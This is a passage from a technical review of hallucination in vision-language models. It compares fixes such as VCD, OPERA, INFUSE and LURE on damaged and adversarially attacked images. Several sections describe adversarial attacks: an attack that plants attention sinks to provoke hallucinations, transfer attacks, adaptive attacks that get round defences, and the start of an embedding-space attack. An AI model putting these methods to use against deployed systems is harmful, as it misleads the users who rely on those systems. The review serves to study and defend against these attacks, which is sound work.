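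The edits also made the task harder, so these increases don't measure poor vision alone. In the grid edit, the model had to describe one picture and ignore three others. For cropping, annotators cut off part of an English word and asked how many letters were visible. A model that recognises the word may count the missing letters too, a mistake closer to the language-prior errors described earlier than to an encoder failure.

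More recent models also handle most image damage well. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models, including several versions of Qwen3-VL, on 133 combinations of damage type and strength, measuring accuracy rather than hallucination specifically. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on the image, most of the mild settings lowered a model's accuracy by one point or less. How bad an image looked to a person did not reliably predict the drop in accuracy. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which distorts fine local structure, lowered it by 8.1.

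### Two prompts that helped GPT-4V

Ding and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4V, neither of which required any training. One added a reminder to the prompt to concentrate on the image. The other added examples of altered images with correct answers. The table gives the share of GPT-4V's descriptions that contained a hallucination:

| Alteration | No remedy | Examples | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
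| Noise | 54.2% | 54.2% | 51.2% |
| Blur | 54.6% | 56.2% | 46.7% |
| Fog | 56.7% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Pixelation | 61.7% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Four-picture grid | 98.3% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Cropping | 73.3% | 67.0% | 70.0% |

The reminder helped most with grids, where the model mainly needed to attend to the right picture, and did very little for cropping. The models' cropping scores differ by multiples of about 3.3 points, which suggests around 30 test images, so the fall from 73.3% to 70.0% may reflect a change on a single image.

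Both remedies also improved the yes/no score in every scenario. But the paper reports no results for the remedies on clean images, so we don't know how far scores drop on damaged images when a remedy is in use. With the reminder, GPT-4V scored 49.0% on noisy images, higher than its 47.3% on clean images without the reminder. A prompt can't restore detail that noise has destroyed, so the reminder probably made GPT-4V answer more carefully in general, which would have helped on clean images too. For fog, the paper gives two scores for GPT-4V without a remedy, 47.8% and 40.1%. The reminder raised the score to 50.5%, a gain of either 2.7 or 10.4 points.

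### Training a model to have stable features

INFUSE is a more direct attempt to make a model's visual features stable. VTI, the steering method described earlier, adjusts the features of every new image, whereas INFUSE changes the model's weights once, during training. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, describe two stages. The first works like this:

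1. Make 100 copies of a training image, each with a different random 97% of its patches masked.
2. Run the copies through the encoder and the projector, and average the resulting vectors to get an anchor, z̄.
3. Train the projector to move the intact image's vector, z, towards the anchor and away from z_old, the vector it produced for the same image one training step earlier.
4. Train the language model so that the internal vector of its own response moves towards that of a response corrected by people, and away from those of hallucinated responses.

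The loss for the third step is

loss = −log[ a ÷ (a + b) ], where a = exp(sim(z, z̄)/τ) and b = exp(sim(z, z_old)/τ)

Here sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss falls as z becomes more similar to the anchor than to its old position, z_old. Sarker and colleagues designed the loss to push z away from z_old because the projector might otherwise barely change.

The second stage trains the model to match each image with its own caption instead of others, alongside ordinary training on correct text. The vision encoder stays frozen throughout. Training used 2,000 examples and took 6.2 GPU-hours.

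On clean images, the results are good. These are the AMBER scores before and after both stages:

| Model | CHAIR | Descriptions with a hallucination | Objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% → 4.2% | 36.4% → 28.2% | 51.0% → 61.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3% → 3.1% | 48.6% → 24.3% | 61.0% → 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.9% → 2.9% | 26.5% → 13.0% | 62.3% → 67.4% |

The models mentioned more of the objects in each image while inventing fewer, so they did not improve by saying less. The evidence is weaker that stable features caused all of the improvement. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score fell only from 7.8% to 7.3% after the first stage, and most of the improvement came with the second. The first stage also includes training on corrected text, so stable features may not fully explain even that initial drop.

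The masking also hides almost all of the image. An encoder that divides an image into 576 patches, as LLaVA-1.5's does, would receive about 17 of them from each copy. Those patches will often miss the object in question, although Sarker and colleagues describe such changes as preserving the meaning of the image. The same doubt applied to VTI's reported mask ratio of 0.99.

### The missing comparison

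In an appendix, Sarker and colleagues damaged the test images and measured the trained version of LLaVA-1.5 again. The HallusionBench column shows its accuracy on question pairs, and the other two come from AMBER:

| Damage | HallusionBench pairs | Objects covered | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 61.1% | 28.2% |
| Rotation | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.1% |
| Cropping | 36.1% | 47.0% | 31.2% |
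| 30% masked | 23.7% | 49.2% | 30.2% |
| 60% masked | 22.7% | 45.2% | 35.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 22.9% | 50.0% | 39.0% |

Rotation and cropping raised hallucination by two or three points, and noise raised it by nearly 11. Masking 30% of the image cut accuracy on the question pairs by 15 points, even though the model had trained on much heavier masking.

Every row describes the model after INFUSE training. Without results for the untreated model on damaged images, the table can't show that the training made LLaVA-1.5 more robust. Noise raised the trained model's hallucination rate by 10.8 points. The untreated model's rate is 36.4% on clean images. If noise raised that to 47.2%, the increase would be the same for both models, and INFUSE would have improved accuracy without improving robustness. If noise raised it to 60%, INFUSE would have made the model much less sensitive to noise. If noise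 raised it to only 40%, the trained model would be the more sensitive of the two.

The trained model hallucinated more on noisy images (39.0%) than the untreated one did on clean images (36.4%). Coverage also fell by at least 11 points under every kind of damage, so the small rises in hallucination may make the model look more robust than it is. Cropping and masking can also remove an object that the original labels still count as present. Unless somebody relabelled the images, a model that guessed the missing object would be marked correct.

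A separate graph compares untreated LLaVA-1.6 with the same model after the first stage of training, on a small part of AMBER. The trained model hallucinated less on damaged images. But it also hallucinated less on clean images (35.4% against 48.6% on the full benchmark), so we would expect a lower rate on damaged images even if the damage did as much harm as before.

Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, made the full comparison. Their method, CIPHER, starts with photographs that an image generator has edited to include something false, such as a bunch of grapes. The team recorded how these edits changed the model's internal vectors and found the main directions of change, v₁ to vᵣ. When the model describes a new image, CIPHER removes those directions from the vectors in the upper half of the language model:

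h ← h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ)vⱼ

CIPHER reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs on clean images from 19.5% with ordinary beam search to 13.1%. Dastmalchi and colleagues then added Gaussian noise at five strengths and tested the model with and without CIPHER. The noise increased hallucination in both cases, but the model hallucinated less with CIPHER at every strength, and the gap was wider under severe noise.

CIPHER's noise test is the best evidence here that a hallucination fix can add robustness to ordinary image damage, but the result could be explained without any improvement in vision. When noise hides most of a picture, the model has to guess more, and CIPHER, which works inside the language model, may suppress those guesses. The test also reports CHAIR without coverage, so the model may simply have named fewer objects.

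### Blur and misleading backgrounds cause different errors

Average results over many kinds of damage can hide differences in how the model goes wrong. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, compared two measures of uncertainty on blurred images and on images with another background mixed in. The usual measure, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and records how widely they vary. Their new measure, semantic divergence, compares the answers for the whole image with those for a crop, v′, that keeps only the objects relevant to the question:

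semantic divergence = Σₛ P(s | v′) log[ P(s | v′) ÷ P(s | v) ]

where v is the whole image and s runs over the possible meanings. Semantic entropy increased slightly for both kinds of change. Semantic divergence stayed steady under blur and rose sharply with the mixed-in background.

For example, suppose blur makes an animal so indistinct that the model answers "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, for both the whole image and the crop. Semantic entropy is 0.69, but the divergence is zero because the two answer distributions match. Now suppose the picture is sharp, but a kennel in the background leads the model to answer "dog" 90% of the time. With the kennel cropped out, it answers "cat" 90% of the time. Entropy on the whole image is only 0.33 because the model's answers are fairly consistent, but the divergence is 1.76.

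Blur removes evidence, while the mixed-in background adds evidence for something false. A fix that makes a model more cautious when it can't see clearly might help with blur but do nothing for the mixed-in background, where the model is confident. Adversarial images can also make a false answer look well supported, so a model's tolerance of blur is a particularly weak guide to how it will handle them.

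The distinction matters less for detecting errors in practice. On AdVQA, a set of questions designed to provoke mistakes, adding semantic divergence to entropy raised InternVL2's AUROC only from 0.755 to 0.768.

The effect of repairing damaged features also varies with the damage. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), restoring the features of mildly blurred images raised accuracy on GQA questions from 59.3% to 60.2%, but the same repair lowered accuracy on severely blurred images from 55.3% to 54.6%. These differences are small, but they give little reason to expect one repair to work for all image damage.

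### From average damage to the worst case

A test with random noise estimates the average of the loss L over random changes to the image, but resistance to attack depends on the maximum of L over all changes within the attack budget. A fix can lower the average without affecting the maximum. The gap between average and worst case is already large in Saxena and colleagues' tests, which did not optimise the image damage to fool the model. For the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the average drop on MMBench works out at about 1.7 points across the 133 settings, but the worst setting lowered the score by 29.4 points. An attacker has far more than 133 options and can use the model's gradients to choose among them.

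Random testing may never find the harmful changes to an image. In the simplified model from earlier, all 150,528 colour values of an image have the same small influence on the answer. If the answer flips when their combined effect reaches a tenth of the maximum the budget allows, an attacker can flip it by moving every value a tenth of the budget in the right direction. Noise that randomly moves every value up or down by the full budget would flip it with a probability below 10⁻³²⁶. A researcher could test billions of noisy copies and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

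Real models are more complicated, but the direction of a change to the image matters for them too. *Poison as Cure* (2025), the paper that introduced VAP, compared its optimised noise with Gaussian noise of equal strength on eight VLMs. The Gaussian noise gave consistently worse results, so the benefit depended on the pattern of the noise and not just its size. An attacker also chooses the pattern, but does so to make the model's answers worse.

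Sarker and colleagues do prove a bound that covers any change to the image, including an attack. Let μ be the average vector over the masked copies of an image. Then

| P(hallucination | z) − P(hallucination | μ) | ≤ L‖z − μ‖

where L here is a constant that limits how strongly the language model's output can respond to a shift in the visual vector. If L is 0.5 and the vector is 0.1 away from μ, the probability of hallucination can differ by at most five percentage points. At a distance of 2, the limit is 100 points, which is no limit at all. INFUSE trains for small shifts under random masking, while an attacker searches for a large one. Because the encoder stays frozen, an attacker can move its output exactly as far as before. The retrained projector might pass on less of that movement, but the appendix test included no attack that could show whether it does.

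Poor results on ordinary damage don't prove that a model is vulnerable to adversarial images either. If random noise within the attack budget fools a model, an attacker can use the same noise, so the model fails both tests. But fog, cropping and heavy noise change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model could fail on those and still withstand small attacks. Saxena and colleagues treat the two kinds of robustness as separate subjects, as does *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which tests only ordinary damage.

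## Do decoding and retraining fixes hold up when the image is attacked?

*Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five hallucination fixes on images altered to make VLMs hallucinate. The test used LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, with and without the fixes. Two of the fixes change decoding (the procedure that picks each next word), two retrain the model, and one edits the finished caption. Most of the fixed models still hallucinated less on attacked images than the unfixed model did, but the attack often removed a large part of the benefit. How much remained also depends heavily on how the unfixed model generates its captions.

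### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning seems to warrant. In text-only models, it is often the first token. One explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so when nothing in the text is especially useful, the surplus goes to a token that is always visible. VLMs also develop sinks partway through a caption, often at a full stop or comma. Up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's captions were punctuation or other tokens with little meaning.

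In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) linked these sinks to hallucination. They suggest that a sink holds a rough summary of the caption so far, and that later words depend on this summary more than on the image. If the summary includes a road, the model may mention cars that aren't in the image.

Wang and colleagues trace the habit to training data. Captions written by GPT-4 tend to describe the image first and then add remarks about mood, minor details or what might be happening. The team scored how well each sentence matched its image and found that the match worsened after the first few sentences, both in the training captions and in captions the models wrote. Sinks tended to appear where the match worsened.

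None of this shows that sinks cause hallucinations. Longer captions contain more full stops, and models hallucinate more towards the end of a caption. The attack offers somewhat better evidence, because images altered to produce sinks also led to more hallucinations, but altering an image can affect a model in other ways too.

The attack is designed to increase the number of hallucinations in a caption while keeping it fluent, without targeting any particular false statement. The attacker needs full access to one VLM and can then use the altered images on other VLMs. The perturbation budgets were 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255.

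GPT-4 scored the captions by comparing each sentence with a detailed description of the image, and human experts checked some of the results. For LLaVA-1.5 without a fix, the attack raised the share of hallucinated sentences from 42.4% to 47.6% by the experts' count and from 45.2% to 53.0% by GPT-4's. The attack does increase hallucination, but GPT-4's scores may overstate the increase.

### Random noise as a control

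The team also tried random noise with the same budgets. Across 36 combinations of four unfixed models, three budgets and three decoding methods, the attack raised the share of hallucinated sentences every time, while random noise raised it in 15. With beam search, which keeps several partial captions and extends the most promising ones, noise at 8/255 changed LLaVA-1.5's rate from 59.6% to 57.4% and MiniGPT-4's from 58.1% to 58.7%. The attack raised them to 65.1% and 64.6%.

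The control also shows roughly how imprecise these measurements are. The 36 changes under random noise averaged −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Noise at 2/255 raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 5.2 points, more than the attack did at the same budget (3.3 points). A difference of two or three points between fixes is therefore weak evidence that one works better than the other.

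### How the five fixes work

OPERA changes beam search so that captions with strong sinks are less likely to win:

1. Keep five partial captions at each step.
2. In each one, look at the attention among the most recently generated words. For each word, scale up the attention weights that it receives and multiply them together. The largest product, φ, measures the strongest sink.
3. Subtract a multiple of φ from the score of each possible next word: score = logit − αφ, where the logit is the model's raw score for that word and α is normally 1.
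4. If the same word keeps coming out as the strongest sink, go back to that word and choose a different continuation.

Suppose three words attend to a full stop with weights of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.08. OPERA multiplies each weight by 50 and then multiplies the results together, so φ is 3 × 2.5 × 4 = 30. A word that received only 0.01 from each would score 0.125. The calculation leaves out attention to the image, so OPERA changes which words follow a sink but not how the model processes the image.

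Huang and colleagues report that OPERA reduced the share of Shikra's captions with an invented object from 50.4% to 36.2%. For LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 48.8% to 44.6%, only slightly below the 45.0% with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word each time. OPERA also made little difference on POPE, where the answers are too short for sinks to matter much.

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), whose effect on POPE's yes rate came up earlier, runs the model on both the original image v and a noisy copy v′. With x as the text so far, it combines the two sets of logits:

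p(y) = softmax[ (1 + α) logit(y | v, x) − α logit(y | v′, x) ]

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α is again normally 1. The noise is meant to hide the picture, so that the scores for the noisy copy mostly reflect what the model would predict without it. For a photograph of a black banana, suppose the logits for "yellow" and "black" are 2.0 and 1.8 with the original image, and 2.5 and 0.5 with the noisy copy. The combined scores are 1.5 for "yellow" and 3.1 for "black", so the correct colour now scores higher. A second rule, the plausibility constraint, discards any word whose probability on the original image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

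*Less is More* teaches a model when to stop. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argue that very detailed training captions push models to continue after they have described everything they can make out. Ordinary training reinforces this. Whenever the training caption continues, it penalises the model for giving any probability to the token that ends the caption. Their version leaves that token out of the calculation unless the caption really does end there:

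p(y) = exp(z_y) ÷ Σ exp(z_j), summed over every token j except the end token

where z is a token's logit. When the caption does end, training proceeds as usual. The model thus learns when to stop without learning to suppress stopping elsewhere. With this training on detailed captions, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 40.2%. Average length fell from 101 words to 80, and the captions mentioned 75.7% of the objects present, down from 77.1%.

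*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LRV-Instruction, a training set of 400,000 instructions covering 16 tasks. It includes negative examples, whose instructions assume something false about the image, such as a question about the dog in a picture without a dog. The correct answer rejects the premise. Models trained on such examples can learn to answer "No" to misleading instructions, according to *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024). But a request to describe an image contains no false premise, so this training may do little for captions.

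LURE edits a caption after the original model has written it, so it belongs with the methods that check answers afterwards. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, based it on three signs that an object may be hallucinated: it often occurs with other objects in the picture, the model gave the word a low probability, or the word comes late in the caption. To train a second VLM, they had GPT-3.5 add likely but absent objects to accurate captions, and they replaced uncertain or late objects with a placeholder. The second VLM learned to restore the accurate caption from the image and the corrupted text. On a new caption, LURE replaces uncertain and late objects with placeholders, and the second VLM fills them in or removes them.

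### How much of the benefit survives

The table shows the percentage of sentences with a hallucination on clean images and on images attacked at 8/255. The last column shows how many percentage points each fix was below the unfixed model, before and after the attack. The unfixed models used beam search.

| Model and fix | Clean | Attacked | Increase | Advantage over no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
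| LLaVA-1.5, no fix | 59.6% | 65.1% | 5.5 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.3% | 55.9% | 5.6 | 9.4 → 9.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.4% | 62.4% | 11.0 | 8.2 → 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is More | 43.7% | 52.8% | 9.0 | 15.9 → 12.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, no fix | 58.1% | 64.6% | 6.5 | – |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.7% | 59.0% | 15.3 | 14.4 → 5.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.2% | 71.4% | 4.2 | −9.1 → −6.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.6% | 60.0% | 11.4 | 9.6 → 4.6 |

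Every fixed model except the one trained on LRV-Instruction hallucinated less under attack than the unfixed model. But the attack usually raised the fixed model's hallucination rate by more than the unfixed model's, so the advantage shrank. VCD lost about two thirds of its advantage, OPERA on MiniGPT-4 lost about three fifths, and LURE lost half. At the smaller attack budget of 5/255, OPERA's advantage on MiniGPT-4 almost vanished (60.8% with OPERA, 61.0% without).

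The exception is OPERA on LLaVA-1.5, which kept nearly all of its advantage. OPERA was built to suppress sinks, and this attack tries to create them, so OPERA should resist it best of the five. It is unclear why it worked so much better on one model than on the other.

LRV-Instruction made MiniGPT-4's captions worse before any attack, and they stayed worse under attack, so its increase being the smallest in the table is not a sign of robustness.

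A fixed model also has more correct sentences to lose, which explains part of the pattern. On LLaVA-1.5, the number of correct sentences fell by 13% from clean to attacked images without a fix, 16% with Less is More and 23% with VCD. The difference between 13% and 16% may be noise. On MiniGPT-4, the number fell by 15% without a fix, 22% with LURE and 27% with OPERA. The models with VCD, LURE and OPERA therefore do seem to have been more sensitive to the attack.

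VCD's formula suggests a reason for its result. VCD raises the scores of words that the original image supports more strongly than a noisy copy does. Because the added noise may break up an attacker's carefully arranged pixel changes, VCD may amplify the attack as if it were real visual evidence. For example, if "surfboard" has a logit of 3 on the attacked image and 1 on the noisy copy, VCD raises it to 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Comparing VCD's two sets of logits on clean and attacked images could test this explanation.

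The other fixes also have weak points. Yue and colleagues found that a model became less likely to stop generating text when they joined a second image to the first, so stopping evidently depends on the image, which an attacker can alter. LURE's second model receives the same attacked image as the first. LURE also treats the first model's uncertainty about an object as a warning sign, and an attack that makes that model confident of a false object removes this sign.

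Wang and colleagues claim more than these figures support when they write that the attack brought hallucination "back to the level when no defenses are in place". If that level is the unfixed model's under the same attack, the five fixed models that had an advantage all stayed below it. If it is the unfixed model's level on clean images, VCD, LURE and OPERA on MiniGPT-4 ended up above it, but OPERA and Less is More on LLaVA-1.5 did not.

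Their example is LRV-Instruction, where 75.5% of the words in captions of attacked images were hallucinated, compared with 68.0% for the unfixed model. But LRV-Instruction was also worse on clean images (70.8% against 62.8%). LURE would have been a better example, because its rate was nine points lower than the unfixed model's on clean images but practically the same under attack, at 67.9%.

### The choice of baseline

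The comparison looks quite different when the unfixed model uses another decoding method. Wang and colleagues put these results in an appendix. For LLaVA-1.5, the percentages of hallucinated sentences were:

| LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No fix, beam search | 59.6% | 65.1% |
| No fix, nucleus sampling | 48.0% | 55.7% |
| No fix, greedy decoding | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| OPERA | 50.3% | 55.9% |
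| VCD | 51.4% | 62.4% |
| Less is More | 43.7% | 52.8% |

Under attack, Less is More made almost no difference compared with greedy decoding, and OPERA and VCD did worse. Results for MiniGPT-4 were roughly similar. Its hallucination rate under attack was 57.4% with greedy decoding and no fix, compared with 59.0% with OPERA, 60.0% with LURE and 71.4% with LRV-Instruction. On clean images, OPERA and LURE did reduce MiniGPT-4's rate below the 54.4% it had with greedy decoding.

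The fair baseline depends on the fix. OPERA modifies beam search, so comparing it with beam search isolates its effect, although the baseline kept three partial captions and OPERA's default is five. VCD normally draws words at random, so its closest match is nucleus sampling. Compared with that, VCD made LLaVA-1.5 worse both before and after the attack. The right baseline for the two retrained models and LURE is unclear because the team report only that they used the official code and default settings. But for someone who just wants fewer hallucinations under attack, greedy decoding apparently works as well as any of the five fixes.

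The beam-search baseline also looks unusually high. With beam search, LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions averaging about 25 words per sentence, compared with 18 under greedy decoding, and longer sentences have more room for errors. In Huang and colleagues' tests, beam search and greedy decoding were less than four points apart on this model. Those tests measured the share of captions with an invented object, so the comparison is loose. Yue and colleagues used the same measure and found much smaller benefits on clean images. VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate from 50.0% to 48.6%, and OPERA lowered it to 47.8%.

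The fixes were tested only on captions. Wang and colleagues also measured how accurately the unfixed LLaVA-1.5 answered general questions about images, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 52.3% under attack at 8/255. The caption results don't show whether a fix would raise that accuracy or reduce the drop.

### Did the attacker know about the fix?

Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who has full access to one model and then attacks other models, which may have fixes in place. They don't state whether the images used to test the fixes were built using the fixed or the unfixed models.

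OPERA and VCD don't change the model's weights, so images built on the unfixed LLaVA-1.5 are still white-box attacks on the underlying network. But the published attack doesn't account for OPERA's penalty or VCD's noisy copy of the image. An adaptive attack would include them and could well do more damage.

Whether the images came from the original model matters more for the two retrained models, Less is More and LRV-Instruction. If they did, these models were tested against a transfer attack from a closely related model, and an attacker with access to the retrained weights could probably raise their rates further. LURE adds a second VLM, and an attacker who knew about it could try to mislead both models with one image.

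The team call OPERA an adaptive strategy because it targets the sinks the attack relies on. That makes OPERA well matched to this attack, but the attack itself isn't adaptive, because it wasn't designed to get around OPERA. The results in the tables are best read as a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker could do.

### Stopping before the sink

Since hallucinations tend to follow sinks, Wang and colleagues also tried a simple defence: detect a sink as it forms and end the caption there. They tested it on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and measured the share of hallucinated words:

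| Model | Clean, no defence | Clean, early stopping | Attacked at 8/255, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 77.3% | 52.6% | 70.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 56.0% | 53.7% | 59.9% |

Without early stopping, the rates under attack were 78.1% for InstructBLIP and 59.4% for MiniGPT-4. Early stopping therefore kept about a third of its benefit on InstructBLIP and none on MiniGPT-4. The increase under attack can mislead on its own. On InstructBLIP, the attack added 17 points with early stopping and less than one without it, but the model was still more accurate with early stopping.

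The captions became much worse. Their average length fell from 103 words to 47 for InstructBLIP and from 80 to 51 for MiniGPT-4. GPT-4's rating of their quality fell from 8.6 to 5.6 (about 35%) for InstructBLIP and from 8.8 to 6.4 (about 27%) for MiniGPT-4. The paper's text gives a reduction of 63.67%, which doesn't match its own scores. A caption that stops mid-thought is hard to use even if it contains fewer errors, and the attack still worked on the shortened captions.

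### Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucination at all?

VCD may not reduce hallucination even on clean images, which would make its poor result under attack less surprising. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE. But Yin and colleagues found that VCD makes models answer "yes" more often, and they argue that such gains do not come from perceiving the image better.

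They tested this with two deliberately crude substitutes. One added an instruction to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. On POPE's random split, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose over greedy decoding by 0.5 points with the instruction, 1.5 with VCD and 2.5 with the forced change. The forced change did better than VCD even though it ignores the image in close cases. All of these methods help when a model answers "no" too often, as models usually do on POPE.

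The second part of their argument concerns the plausibility constraint. The original tests compared VCD with direct sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that wasn't in the picture. Direct sampling would get this wrong about one time in eleven. The constraint removes any answer below a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, which rules out "yes", so the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding would have done the same without a noisy copy of the image.

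Yin and colleagues then applied the constraint alone, using POPE questions on GQA images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the co-occurrence split rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for the whole of VCD. On the random split, the constraint accounted for less of VCD's gain, raising accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with 86.6% for VCD. The rest of the gain could come from the shift towards "yes", or from a real benefit that this test can't separate from that shift.

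In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined VCD's correction for each question. VCD is meant to push the answer away from "yes" when the object is absent and leave correct "yes" answers alone. They put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5, which wrongly answered "yes" to 257 of them. VCD pushed 96.5% of those wrong answers further towards "yes". The average push was 3.3 log-odds (the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no") for wrong answers and 3.6 for correct ones.

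The size of VCD's adjustment barely distinguished a wrong "yes" from a correct one, with an AUROC of 0.52. To check that the test could detect a useful correction, the researchers built an artificial one that took account of whether the object was present, and it scored 0.885. They also found that the model's internal vectors for the noisy copy of the image still contained much of the information about whether the object was there. Subtracting the noisy copy's output from the original's may therefore cancel the signal that VCD needs.

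Their simplest control replaced VCD's correction with a single number added to the "yes" score for every question. The best number gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.0% for VCD and 85.5% for greedy decoding. They chose that number on the same questions they used to score it, which slightly inflates its accuracy. But using VCD's average correction as the number, without tuning, still gave 86.5%. So on these questions, varying the correction from image to image made VCD less accurate.

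Captions give a similar result, and here the tests include more recent models. The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD includes the constraint, so adding the contrast gave worse results than the constraint alone on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 51.4%, lower than the 57.2% with VCD. Their analysis of individual corrections covers only one model and one benchmark, and CHAIR recognises only 80 types of object. Still, the caption results agree with those of Yin and colleagues, who found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from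 21.6% with greedy decoding to 25.4%.

These findings give little reason to expect VCD to protect a model from adversarial images, or from the jailbreaks that researchers have also tried to stop with VCD and OPERA. A general push towards "yes" could help the model report a real refrigerator that an attacker has hidden, but it also makes a false answer more likely when the attacker makes the model see a refrigerator that isn't there.

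## Does checking answers with several models help against both?

A developer can also check a VLM's answers without changing its training or decoding, by asking follow-up questions or consulting other vision models. In a simple version, LURE edits finished captions with a second VLM. Checking might also help against attacks, because an image built to fool one model may not fool another. The main evidence comes from two closely related systems, Hydra and ORCA. Both made VLMs more accurate on clean images and usually on attacked ones, but the strongest VLM in the ORCA tests lost nearly all of the benefit under attack.

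### How the checking systems work

Woodpecker (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses other models to check and correct a VLM's answer. GPT-3.5 picks out the objects mentioned in the answer and writes questions about them. An object detector, Grounding DINO, determines whether each object is present and how many there are. BLIP-2, a VLM that tends to give short answers, handles questions about colours, positions and actions. Woodpecker turns the results into a list of plain statements, and GPT-3.5 rewrites the original answer to agree with them.

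Most of Woodpecker's improvement comes from its tools. To show this, the Woodpecker team replaced the VLM with a dummy that answered "yes" to everything. The detector alone accounted for most of the improvement on questions about whether objects exist and how many there are. On the random split of POPE, four VLMs scored between 54.7% and 86.0% by themselves, and between 85.3% and 87.7% with Woodpecker. Because such different models ended up with nearly the same score, their answers were probably coming from the tools they shared.

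LogicCheckGPT uses no outside vision model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Closed Loop*, start from the idea that a VLM contradicts itself more often about objects it has invented. If the VLM mentions an apple, LogicCheckGPT asks it to describe the apple. Suppose it says the apple is red. LogicCheckGPT then asks for all the red objects in the image, without mentioning apples. If the answer includes an apple, the loop is closed. The score for an object o is

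S(o) = closed loops ÷ questions asked about o

and LogicCheckGPT removes objects that score below a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the VLM. An apple with one closed loop out of five scores 0.2, so it would be removed from an answer by LLaVA-1.5, whose threshold was 0.4.

Hydra and ORCA combine the two approaches by using outside vision models and asking questions about attributes. They are practically the same system and should count as one body of evidence. Three of *HYDRA*'s four authors also wrote *ORCA*, and the papers report the same POPE scores for the VLMs they both test. *HYDRA* adds LLaVA-1.5 and a comparison with Woodpecker and LogicCheckGPT, while *ORCA* gives fuller results for each attack.

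### One question in ORCA's loop

ORCA stands for Observe–Reason–Critique–Act. A language model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, runs the process and decides what to ask the vision models next based on their answers so far. It receives only text, not the image. The vision models are the VLM under test, a small object detector called DETR, and two smaller models that answer questions about images, PaliGemma and BLIP.

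Yu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a photograph of a frisbee and the question of whether there is a person in the image:

1. ORCA gets a list of objects from DETR and a caption from the VLM. DETR finds no person. The caption leaves it unclear whether a person threw the frisbee.
2. The agent converts each output into an answer to the question: "no" from the detector and "unclear" from the caption.
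3. It applies a fixed rule. If the detector's answer is "yes", the final answer is "yes", whatever the caption says. If both answers are "no", the final answer is "no". Anything else counts as unresolved, as it does here.
4. The agent asks the VLM to describe the person. If the VLM mentions a brown shirt, the agent asks the VLM, PaliGemma and BLIP which objects are wearing a brown shirt.
5. It compares the replies. If they agree well enough, it answers. Otherwise it asks more questions, for up to three rounds, and then decides from everything it has collected.

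The fourth step matters because asking a VLM to describe a person can lead it to invent one. The follow-up question doesn't mention a person, so an invented person is less likely to appear again in the replies.

The agent's text comes from models that processed the attacked image, so changes to the image can still affect its reasoning, although Yu and colleagues argue that reasoning in text protects it from them. The rule in step 3 also has two weaknesses. A false detection by DETR settles the answer immediately, and if an attack hides an object from both DETR and the VLM, their answers agree and the loop never starts.

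### Two transfer attacks

Adversarial Illusions targets encoders that place images, text and sound in one shared space, where related items have similar vectors. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, choose a target, such as a piece of text, and use PGD to change an image until its vector is close to the target's. The attack minimises

loss = 1 − cos( E(x + δ), T(y) )

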